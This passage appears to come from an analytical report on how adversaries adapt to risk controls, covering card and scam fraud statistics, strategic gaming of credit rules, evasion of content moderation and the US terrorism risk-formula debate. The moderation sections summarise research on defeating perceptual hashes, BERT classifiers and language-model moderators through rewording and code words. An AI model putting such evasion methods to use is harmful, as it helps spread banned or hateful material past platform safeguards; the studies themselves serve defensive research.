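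Late labels also make drift harder to notice. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), researchers mostly diagnose drift in card fraud when the detector's error rate rises. If the errors are discovered only through complaints, the diagnosis is as late as the labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that detectors that learn from labelled frauds are particularly good at catching attacks that were already under way when they were trained. A criminal with a new method therefore benefits most from the delay.

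### Chip cards and online fraud

Better protection can also lead criminals to change targets. The best-known example of this displacement began with the chip on payment cards. A magnetic stripe gives terminals the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which a copied stripe can't do.

UK Finance credits chip cards for a decline in counterfeit card fraud that began in 2008, first because Britain adopted them and then because other countries did. Criminals still hide readers in cash machines and ticket machines, but they typically use the copied cards in countries that have not yet moved to chip and PIN, so some of the fraud has moved abroad. The common account is that much of the rest moved online, where shops cannot read the chip.

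| | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfeit card losses** | £36.9m | £16.3m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| **Remote purchase losses** | £432.3m | £506.4m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| **Remote purchase cases** | 1.44m | 2.05m | 2.13m | 3.20m |
| **Card fraud stopped by banks** | £986.0m | £1,126.4m | £1,021.6m | £1,333.3m |

These British figures give that account only limited support. Between 2016 and 2018, counterfeit losses fell by £20.6 million while remote purchase losses rose by £74.1 million. Even if all £20.6 million had moved online, it would explain little more than a quarter of the rise. By 2023 both types of loss had fallen below their 2018 levels. But the figures start eight years after counterfeiting began to decline, so they may miss the period when most of the fraud moved online.

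Growth in shopping could also help explain the 122% rise in remote purchase fraud cases between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance's ratio of fraud to card spending implies that card spending rose by about 42% over the same period, before allowing for inflation. Online spending probably grew faster than card spending as a whole, so it could account for more of the rise in cases than the 42% suggests.

There is clearer evidence that criminals favour less protected payments. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, which usually means two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement doesn't apply. Payments to distant sellers may have been riskier even before the rule, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. In new types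 of fraud within the area, criminals often target exempt payments or manipulate customers into approving fraudulent ones.

Criminals in Britain get around one-time passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them. They then use the passcodes to approve purchases or add the customers' cards to digital wallets on their own phones. UK Finance credits these security checks with lowering the average loss per case, which in remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Criminals responded by defrauding many more cards for smaller amounts.

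Losses alone do not show how hard criminals are trying. Adding the card fraud that banks stopped to the fraud that succeeded gives a rough measure of attempted fraud, which rose by 20%, from £1.60 billion in 2016 to £1.93 billion in 2025, while losses fell by 4%. Card spending grew faster than attempted fraud, so attempts per pound spent fell by about 15%. Pressure on the system therefore rose if measured by total attempts but fell if measured by attempts per pound spent, and a regulator with only the loss figures could calculate neither. The measure of attempts is rough partly because banks may have counted some genuine payments that they blocked by mistake as prevented fraud.

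### When the customer makes the payment

Britain's banks use the term authorised push payment fraud for scams in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, while losses from payments that the customer had not authorised fell by 2%. A detector designed to spot impostors has little evidence of these scams, because the real customer is using their usual phone and enters the right password.

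In 2020, more than half of the losses came from scams that diverted a payment meant for a legitimate recipient. A criminal might pose as a house buyer's solicitor and send new account details for the deposit. By 2025, diversion scams accounted for less than a quarter of losses. Banks can now warn customers when the payee's name does not match the account, which helps against diversion. The warning helps less when the victim intends to pay the criminal, believing that an investment or an online shop is genuine. Losses from scams in which the victim intends to pay the criminal rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

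This pattern fits displacement better than the recent counterfeit figures do, because fraud fell where the new checks work and rose where they don't. But victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, so some of the frauds recorded in 2025 began much earlier. Banks have also had to reimburse many victims since October 2024, which may have encouraged more people to report their losses.

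Criminals may also be changing how they collect the money. *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes fraudsters who persuade victims to approve card payments instead of bank transfers. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and customers, warned about this in September 2024. In June 2026 it told Which? that complaints about scams using a mix of payment types were still rising. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, attributes the shift to better controls on transfers and compares fraud to a balloon: "squeeze it and it expands somewhere else". The complaints suggest the method is spreading, but they don't show how much of this fraud would otherwise have gone through bank transfers.

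In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, while malware and remote access to victims' devices declined. The company interprets this as criminals moving from exploiting technical flaws to exploiting human behaviour. BioCatch has a commercial interest here, but UK Finance's loss figures for the same year are consistent with this.

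In payment fraud, harm per case is a poor guide to the number of cases. In the first half of 2026, the average loss was about £2,280 when the customer authorised the payment and £210 when the customer did not, but there were nearly 12 times as many unauthorised cases. Total losses were similar, at £316 million and £343.5 million, so a risk scale that multiplied cases by average loss would put the two crimes close together. However, they need very different defences. A bank can stop an impostor by asking for better proof of identity, but this does not stop an investment scam, because the victim is the real customer and can supply any proof the bank asks for.

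Victims of authorised scams also tend to get less of their money back. UK Finance says banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud, but they returned only 65% of the money lost in authorised scams in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of all losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams like these.

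### Loan applicants who adjust to the rule

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection. Loan applicants, like fraudsters, want a particular answer from the bank, but most are honest and intend to repay. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that a bank must decide quickly about a suspicious card payment but can take a few days over a loan. The bank can use those days to ask for documents before it lends any money.

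Some applicants will still try to look better than they are. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls this gaming and defines it as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". In its example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which is a good predictor of success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

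In their model, a decision-maker first publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to accepted applicants and −1 to rejected ones. An applicant with true features *x* then chooses which features *y* to present, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), so as to maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

A rejected applicant gains 2 by being accepted, so they change their features only if doing so costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to judge applicants by their true features and can allow for these changes in advance.

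Suppose a lender has found that people with more than £5,000 in savings usually repay. Applicants can borrow from relatives to inflate their savings, at a cost of £20 in interest and trouble for every £1,000. If the loan is worth £100 to an applicant, it is worth borrowing any amount under £5,000 to get it. The lender can therefore require £10,000 in savings. Applicants with more than £5,000 of their own will find it worthwhile to make up any shortfall, and the rest won't. The lender accepts exactly the people it wanted, though many of them have to spend money pointlessly.

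Suppose one applicant plans to take a £10,000 loan and never repay it. Getting the loan is worth £10,000 to this person instead of £100, so at the same prices it would be worth borrowing nearly £500,000 to present as savings. A savings requirement high enough to stop this would exclude almost every honest customer. The lender needs another defence, such as checking who the applicant is and where the savings came from.

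Fraudsters can also apply again under other names, share what worked, and spread the work of learning the rule over hundreds of applications, whereas an honest borrower has one name and one credit history. Some of what honest borrowers do to improve a score also makes them better risks, since someone who pays off a credit card owes less. Hardt and colleagues similarly note that zero-sum models fit gaming badly, since a good student and a good college both benefit when the student is admitted.

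Gaming is usually a weaker form of adversarial pressure than organised fraud, but there is no sharp boundary between them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where spammers were the ones adjusting to the rule. It classified reviews more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The same mathematics can describe a borrower and a spammer, who differ in how much they gain, what each change costs them, and how often they can try. Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret for fear of gaming, but Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn a rule by watching its decisions, much as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did with a test account.

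UK Finance reported 21,141 cases in 2025 in which criminals applied for card accounts in other people's names, with losses of £16.1 million. The average loss was about £760, nearly six times the average for remote purchase fraud, but there were about 150 remote purchase frauds for every false application. People buy things online far more often than they apply for cards, so the difference in adversarial pressure on each decision is smaller than those counts suggest.

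## Content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, hide or leave up. Social media users often disagree about which posts a platform should remove, whereas a bank and its customers usually agree about which payments are fraudulent. Many people who try to get around a platform's filters have no criminal intent. Large platforms automate much of this work, mainly with fingerprint matching, which recognises copies of material that somebody has already judged, and classifiers, which assess new material.

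### Fingerprints of banned images

The fingerprint is a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. A platform keeps a bank of codes for banned images and blocks any upload whose code is close enough to one in the bank. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain online services in Britain use this method to detect intimate images shared without consent.

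PDQ, an image-matching system that Meta released in 2019, gives each image a code of 256 ones and zeros. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of a code, while the codes of two unrelated images mostly differ by more than 30%. For PDQ, that is at most 25 digits for an edited copy and at least 77 for an unrelated image. A platform that counted two images as a match when their codes differed by 50 digits or fewer would catch most copies and leave most other images alone.

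Matching can go wrong by accident when a moderator puts the wrong picture in the bank. Meta once banked a cartoon that showed police violence in Colombia, and its system then removed identical copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, according to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The software matched the copies correctly, so one bad judgement led to many wrongful removals. The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked items when many users appeal successfully, a recommendation that Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists as "implementing in part".

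Someone who wants to repost a banned image can also alter it until its code falls outside the limit, while people still see much the same picture. Madden and colleagues measured how often this works with 100 images and about 5,000 tries per image. They counted an attack as successful only if the picture stayed similar and at least 30% of its code changed. The best attack succeeded for 1% of images against PDQ, 28% against Apple's NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system that more than 70 companies use. The team concluded that all three systems are notably robust, which is hard to square with the last figure. (Randomly flipping a tenth of each code reduced it to 27%.)

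An earlier study cited in the paper succeeded against PDQ 73% of the time, using up to eight million tries. The methods differed, but the difference between 1% and 73% suggests that a robustness score means little without the number of tries.

Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a system works. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer systems that calculate codes with neural networks. Attackers who knew everything about a system evaded it 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers who couldn't see inside it. The researchers then added a two-part defence. One part compares many slightly noisy versions of the two images and takes the majority verdict. The other makes invisible changes to an image before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise.

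The defence cut the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. But in some systems it also made matching less reliable after ordinary edits such as cropping, so a developer who tested only against attackers could make accidental failures more common without noticing. The invisible changes also help little with an image that first circulates elsewhere.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. A few days later Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) why both of the company's tools had trouble with the video. He wrote that its classifiers missed the broadcast because they needed thousands of examples to learn from and such footage was rare. They also had to tell it apart from harmless video game streams.

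Fewer than 200 people watched the video live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the original, about 4,000 people had viewed it and somebody had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

Facebook added the original's fingerprint to its bank. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed roughly 300,000 more after people had posted them. The sum matches the total of about 1.5 million in the company's earlier account, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked about 80% before anyone could see them. The true share was probably lower, because Facebook could not count copies it never found. Rosen gives no viewing figures for the 300,000 copies removed after posting.

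Those copies got through largely because there were so many versions. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct ones. A core group worked together to re-upload versions edited to defeat the matching. But other people had filmed a television or recorded their own screens, and websites had recut the footage to attract visitors. Some of them wanted to celebrate the killer, some were curious, and some wanted to condemn him.

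Rosen doesn't say how many of the 300,000 copies came from the core group, but he contrasts the video with official Islamic State propaganda, which matching had worked well against. Committed followers spread that propaganda too, but mainstream media didn't rebroadcast it and ordinary users rarely shared it. The comparison suggests that a good part of the difficulty in stopping the Christchurch video came from the wider public, who weren't trying to evade matching. The case is therefore weaker evidence about attackers than it first appears.

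Facebook responded by matching soundtracks as well as pictures, which caught copies whose pictures had changed too much to match. It banned even excerpts in news reports, and it shared the 800 versions with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Matching soundtracks worked at first against both accidental changes and deliberate evasion, but only the core group had any reason to look for a way around it.

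### Offensive words, altered on purpose

Platforms can't calculate a fingerprint for an insult before someone writes it, so they use classifiers for most text. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) measures how much accuracy these classifiers lose when someone deliberately rewords a post. It tests five systems: two built on BERT, a set of three neural networks that vote, Google's Perspective service, and a plain list of offensive words.

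The simulated attacker could not see the target system. A program used a different classifier to choose which words in a tweet to replace, and the researchers then gave the altered tweet to the target. The table shows the share of offensive tweets each system caught in the smaller of two datasets, which had 240 offensive tweets. The figures after rewording are averages over attacks guided by different classifiers.

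| | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT model A** | 69% | 32% |
| **Perspective** | 68% | 41% |
| **Three networks voting** | 66% | 37% |
| **BERT model B** | 61% | 35% |
| **Word list** | 54% | 38% |

The system that did best on the original tweets did worst on the reworded ones. Similarly, Lowd and Meek's more accurate spam filter was easier to beat with test messages. The word list lost the least, but the table omits false alarms, and with 240 tweets a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Across all versions of the attack, the four learned systems lost between 11 and 46 percentage points. On the larger dataset of 3,002 offensive tweets, the losses ranged from 33 to 69 points.

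To check that people could still understand the reworded tweets, the researchers showed 50 of them to human readers. The readers found 70% easy to read, against 74% of the originals. They judged that 31 of the 50 kept their full meaning and 17 kept part of it.

Cruder tricks were much easier to undo. When an attacker replaced letters with unusual lookalikes, the average loss was 37 points, but changing them back to normal letters reduced it to seven. Spell-checkers and similar tools can also repair many misspellings and odd spaces. Rewording leaves no such obvious errors to fix, and Rusert and colleagues suggest regularly retraining the classifier on posts it missed but users or human moderators later caught. Large platforms employ thousands of moderators, so they have a steadier supply of fresh labels than a bank that waits for cardholders to complain.

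### Language models as moderators

Platforms increasingly use large language models for moderation, and these models are trained on enough internet text to recognise common disguises. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested how far this ability helps. They wrote 20 sentences of misinformation about Covid-19 and altered each in seven ways at five strengths, changing up to about half of the words, to make 700 versions. They then asked seven language models whether each version contained misinformation.

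Simple respellings mostly failed to prevent detection. GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of sentences with swapped characters, even at the highest level of alteration. Code words, which replace a telling word with an unrelated one, worked much better. On average, 2.7 code words were enough for GPT-4o-mini to miss half the sentences, and about 1.7 were enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, detection fell significantly as the alterations increased. Models have improved since, so these figures may not apply to the models of late 2026.

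Disguise has a price for the writer, however. When Fillies and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recover the original from a sentence with a single code word, it succeeded only 40% of the time. They describe a writer who wants to be understood but not caught as choosing the amount of alteration *d* that maximises

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)),

where *U* is the share of readers who understand the message and *D* is the chance that the filter detects it. Suppose everyone understands the plain version and the filter catches it 90% of the time. The product is 0.10. If a moderate disguise leaves 70% of readers able to follow and lowers detection to 40%, the product rises to 0.42. A heavy disguise that only 20% can follow, with detection at 10%, brings it back down to 0.18.

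This resembles the spammer's game, except that the poster loses readers instead of spending effort to change a message. It also implies that filters limit some groups more than others. People who already share a code can disguise their posts heavily and still understand one another, while a campaign aimed at the general public has to stay fairly plain. Fillies and colleagues tested one topic in English and used language models in place of human readers, so the general pattern of the trade-off is better supported than any particular number.

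Results in other languages are less encouraging. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports that many leading language models have low detection rates for toxic Chinese text that has been altered. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined disguised characters with indirect wording, so that even restoring the original characters would not reveal an obvious insult. Training a model on these examples made it more robust, as retraining did for the spam filters.

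Moderation can also get worse simply because the source of the text has changed. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text from language models, even when nobody has tried to disguise it.

### Coded language and innocent users

Writing meant to be clear to people but not to automated moderators is called algospeak. Hate groups use it, but so might a teenager who wants to talk about self-harm or a survivor describing an assault, if they expect a filter to hide the plain words. People also use slurs openly without hatred, such as when they reclaim a slur that others used against them or quote an insult to answer it.

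*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google with five million queries. All five missed hate speech that avoided slurs and group names, especially when it was about LGBTQIA+ people. They also removed too many reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and posts merely about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people, often because they treated a word such as "black" as a sign of hatred. The test was static, so both kinds of error appeared without anyone adapting posts to these particular systems.

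A platform that responds to evasion by tightening its filter will usually remove more innocent posts by mistake. For example, if a platform receives 100,000 posts a day and 1,000 of them are hateful, its filter might catch 800 of the hateful posts and wrongly remove 1% of the others, or 990 posts. A stricter threshold might catch 900 hateful posts but wrongly remove 3% of the others, or 2,970. The change would stop 100 more hateful posts a day and wrongly remove 1,980 more innocent ones, many of them presumably from the groups the platform wanted to protect.

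People running hate campaigns and users whose posts are wrongly removed respond differently to moderation. Someone running a hate campaign can try different wording the next day. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled users began to censor themselves or withdrew after platforms wrongly removed their posts. Other users may stay by adopting algospeak, coded wording that avoids moderation, which makes such wording a less reliable sign of bad intent.

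A useful test would therefore include harmless disguised text. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes a dataset of matched neutral and toxic sentences, each in plain and disguised form. With these four versions, a developer can check whether a model is reacting to the toxicity or just to the disguise.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten of the items it removed broke no rule, and that these mistaken removals were less than one in 1,000 of everything people posted. Both figures are averages, so the rates for particular groups could be much higher even if the overall rates look tolerable.

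### False reports

Some attackers want the filter to make mistakes. In mass reporting, a group files many complaints about the same person, hoping the platform will remove that person's posts or account. Meta's *Security* page includes mass reporting, covert influence campaigns and espionage among the more than 200 hostile operations the company has taken down since 2017, but it gives no separate count for mass reporting.

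In content moderation, attackers deliberately cause false alarms by filing malicious complaints, whereas in spam filtering and fraud detection false alarms are a side effect of stopping attackers. This makes it risky to respond quickly to complaints. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook considered giving urgent review to more kinds of report about live video. That could save lives during another attack, but it would also give malicious complainants faster access to reviewers who are under pressure to decide.

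Attacking a fingerprint bank could do more damage, since one wrong entry can remove every copy of a picture, as happened by accident with the Colombian cartoon. The British government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* distinguish verified fingerprints, whose images someone has confirmed as intimate image abuse by the time the fingerprints enter a database, from unverified ones. An unverified entry can protect a victim sooner, but someone could also use one to suppress a lawful picture.

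An attacker might instead try to alter an innocent image to match a banned one. Madden and colleagues tried to produce such close matches against all three of their systems, with the same 5,000 tries and limits on distortion, and failed every time. That is reassuring about casual attackers, but it doesn't show what someone with millions of tries could do.

### Networks that come back

Removing an account doesn't remove the person behind it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The clearest example is Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022. It runs large numbers of crude political advertisements, which Meta says its automated systems usually block before anyone sees them.

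In late January 2026 the campaign stopped for more than a month. It returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it went back to France and Germany. Meanwhile, people linked to the same Russian company were running smaller, separate operations. One had 21 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram, and about 1,300 accounts followed its pages. Meta takes the split as a sign that its pressure has worked, since small campaigns reach fewer people. But small campaigns may also be harder to find, and Meta can count only those it has found.

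A terrorist organisation active in Syria and Iraq returned in larger numbers. Meta removed about 1,100 of its accounts, pages and other assets in December 2024, then 4,300 in a two-week effort in February 2025. By early 2026, Meta had removed about 8,900 since the start of 2025, including about 4,600 in other rounds. A few of those may have been old accounts that Meta had missed.

The organisation had increased its activity on Facebook and Instagram partly because enforcement had changed on other platforms. After the removals, some members talked of moving elsewhere. As with payment fraud, successful enforcement by one company can push the problem onto another.

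Some operators seem to plan for removal. Meta found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes the owners were storing them for later use, because an older account looks more trustworthy than a new one. Anyone with such a stock can routinely replace lost accounts.

Meta looks for these networks mainly through behaviour, such as accounts that act together under false identities, and says these signals are hard to hide completely even with AI-written posts. It has also built tools for particular opponents, including one that uses a language model to help detect links to a terrorist group's propaganda. The tool has found more than 100 such links in over 10,000 comments and shares. Meta reports 100% precision, meaning the tool flagged no innocent links, but precision doesn't measure how many propaganda links it missed.

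### Grave harm and determined uploaders

In content moderation, severity and pressure probably rise together more than they do in spam filtering. The Christchurch video was among the worst material a platform can carry, and a group formed within hours to keep it online. Terrorist organisations rebuild their networks after each removal because propaganda and recruitment matter to them. These uploaders spread the material in large part because of the features that make it harmful. A regulator who knew only the content's severity could reasonably expect determined opponents.

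Companies' reports may exaggerate the connection between severity and adversarial pressure, though. Meta concentrates its enforcement on severe violations and illegal activity, so it is more likely to notice persistence there. It also finds plenty of pressure in less severe categories, such as scams. In 2025 it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone complained, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Scams can ruin people, but most do less damage than a terrorist attack, and Meta ranks scammers among the most adaptable opponents it faces.

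Sharing intimate images without consent can cause severe harm even when there is little adversarial pressure. Ofcom describes the psychological effects on victims as profound. Yet the uploader may be a former partner who posts a picture once, with no technical skill and no plan for getting past a filter. Basic fingerprint matching could stop many such uploaders, though it would be less effective against the organised uploaders who kept changing the Christchurch video.

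## Terrorism risk analysis and the limits of multiplying likelihood by severity

Spammers, fraudsters and people who re-upload banned videos all make failures more frequent, and the usual definition of risk, likelihood times severity, already accounts for frequency. A defender of the single scale can object that rating adversarial pressure separately counts attackers twice. Suppose a system fails 20 times a year, twice by accident and 18 times because someone attacked it, and each failure costs €1,000. The expected damage of €20,000 a year already includes the attacks. If a regulator raised the system's score because people attack it, the same 18 attacks would count once as frequency and again as pressure. On this view, a regulator concerned about attackers should ask for a better estimate of likelihood and keep the scale as it is.

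American terrorism risk analysts argued over much the same point between about 2008 and 2011. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which cities, ports and chemical plants to protect first, but major attacks were too rare for past records to give a reliable estimate of their frequency.

### A formula that works for floods

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the common formula as

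risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Analysts calculate terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. If a port has a 2% chance of an attack in a given year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack does $500 million of damage, the risk is $5 million a year.

The same calculation has long been used for natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that forecasters first used it in the nineteenth century, for floods on the Thames. For a river, the threat is the chance of a given flow, which hydrologists estimate from decades of measurements. The vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage on the flood plain. The committee judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes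 to be near the state of the art. There is some feedback even with floods, since better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, but hurricanes don't change course in response to stronger levees.

For terrorism, the committee called the product "not an adequate calculation tool". The three terms depend on one another, and a decision that changes one changes the others. The committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that capture the dependence between the terms and still multiply them, but it did not think multiplication could represent the feedback among them.

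Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, lists several faults in the formula, including correlation between its terms. Suppose guards watch a gate on half of all days, and an intruder succeeds 10% of the time on guarded days and 90% of the time on unguarded days. An intruder who picks days at random succeeds 50% of the time, but one who watches the gate and comes only when it is unguarded succeeds 90% of the time. The formula allows for this because its vulnerability term is the chance of success given an attack, but an analyst has to know how the intruder picks the day to estimate that chance correctly.

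Cox also objected that the scores for separate targets don't add up to a total risk and are a poor guide to spending. If a group can carry out only one attack and would accept either of two ports as its target, protecting one port may reduce the risk very little.

In practice, threat sometimes had little effect on the risk score. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, used risk scores to help distribute homeland security grants. According to the National Research Council, FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, and for most of these programmes it weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%. In some programmes it cut the threat weight to 10%, partly because scenarios based on known attacks might miss new ones. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula came close to ranking places by population.

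Similarly, DHS screened more than 29,000 chemical sites, selected about 6,400 for regulation and sorted them into four preliminary tiers, apparently almost entirely by possible casualties. These descriptions date from 2010 and may not match current practice, but they show that tiers can mostly reflect severity even when the definition of risk includes attackers.

### Attackers who react to the estimate

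Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening, whatever order the experts choose.

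Expert forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who is unsure what will work might try whichever attack the defender's experts rate as most likely to succeed. The experts' top choice then comes true, but a randomly selected one would also have come true if the attacker had followed it.

Both attackers follow rather odd rules and need to see the ranking. A government can keep a terrorism assessment secret, but anyone can read the risk classes in a published law. An attacker who sees that the law imposes no security duties on a type of system may guess that its maker has spent little on defending it.

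A second problem, which secrecy doesn't solve, is that attackers may learn things the analyst doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out one of two plots and wants only to succeed. Both sides believe plot A has a 30% chance of success and plot B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plot, reducing the deaths from that plot to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

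An analyst who uses only the shared estimates expects plot B and prepares heavily for it. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker chooses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker chooses A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Against this attacker, preparing only for B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both plots saves 576,000. The table gives the corresponding expected deaths.

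| | Attacker cannot investigate plot B | Attacker can investigate plot B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare heavily for B** | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| **Prepare lightly for both** | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The attacker here doesn't react to the defence, because the preparations reduce deaths but not the chance of success. The better choice changes only because the attacker knows more than the defender.

Another of their examples concerns attackers' skill. The hypothetical records below cover two types of attack, also called A and B, by elite and ordinary attackers.

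| | Type A attempts | Type A success rate | Type B attempts | Type B success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elite attackers** | 1,000 | 50% | 11 | 91% |
| **Ordinary attackers** | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| **All attackers** | 1,100 | 46% | 1,011 | 11% |

Both groups succeed more often with type B, but type A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the bottom row would therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushes everyone to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

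The numbers are a little contrived. Brown and Cox don't explain why elite attackers who knew about B's advantage would have chosen A 1,000 times out of 1,011. But the example supports keeping some information about attackers separate, because a defender who had recorded the attackers' skill would have noticed the reversal.

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

The dispute grew out of a 2006 DHS assessment of bioterrorism risk from 28 biological agents. The assessment used event trees, a method from nuclear safety that splits a possible disaster into successive steps and gives each step a probability. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for the terrorists' choices. In a 2008 draft quoted at length in DHS (2008), a National Research Council committee objected that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee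 advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Both sides of the later exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis* included people with a stake in the outcome, since Brown sat on that committee and Bennett managed the assessment.

DHS replied that its probability estimates already accounted for the attacker's intelligence. Its analysts had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions before estimating any probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. DHS's reply is essentially the double-counting objection, since the agency had tried to include attackers in the likelihood term.

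Ezell and colleagues add that every probability estimate, whether for a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the estimator knows. They recommend starting from current defences and intelligence, then reassessing the probabilities whenever the defences change. For instance, fitting airliners with protection against shoulder-fired missiles should lower the estimated chance that terrorists try to use such missiles. They acknowledge that analysts often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk next to the original.

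They also defend using numbers instead of vaguer verbal estimates. In 1951 an American intelligence report described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". When State Department staff asked one of the officials responsible what odds he had in mind, he said 65%, considerably higher than they had assumed. He then asked his co-authors, whose figures ranged from 20% to 80%. With a numerical probability, readers know what the analyst believes, even if the estimate is wrong.

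In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts cannot allow for information they don't have. Reassessing the probabilities after each new defence helps with changes the defender knows about, but it wouldn't reveal what an attacker had learned about plot B. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, which they summarise as finding that experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses.

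Even a good score on past data can be misleading. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The evaluator found that a crude model could come close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, largely by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict, which is what users most need to know about. Similarly, a static test of a spam filter doesn't show how well the filter catches new kinds of spam.

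Ezell and a colleague, Andrew Collins, complained in a letter that Brown and Cox's "toy examples" didn't prove that their methods would work on real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula leads to a bad decision. DHS reported that a second, simpler method confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities in its 2006 assessment. That is some reassurance about the arithmetic, though both methods could still be wrong about terrorists. In 2010 the National Research Council found that DHS had not adequately tested the validity of any of its methods outside natural disasters.

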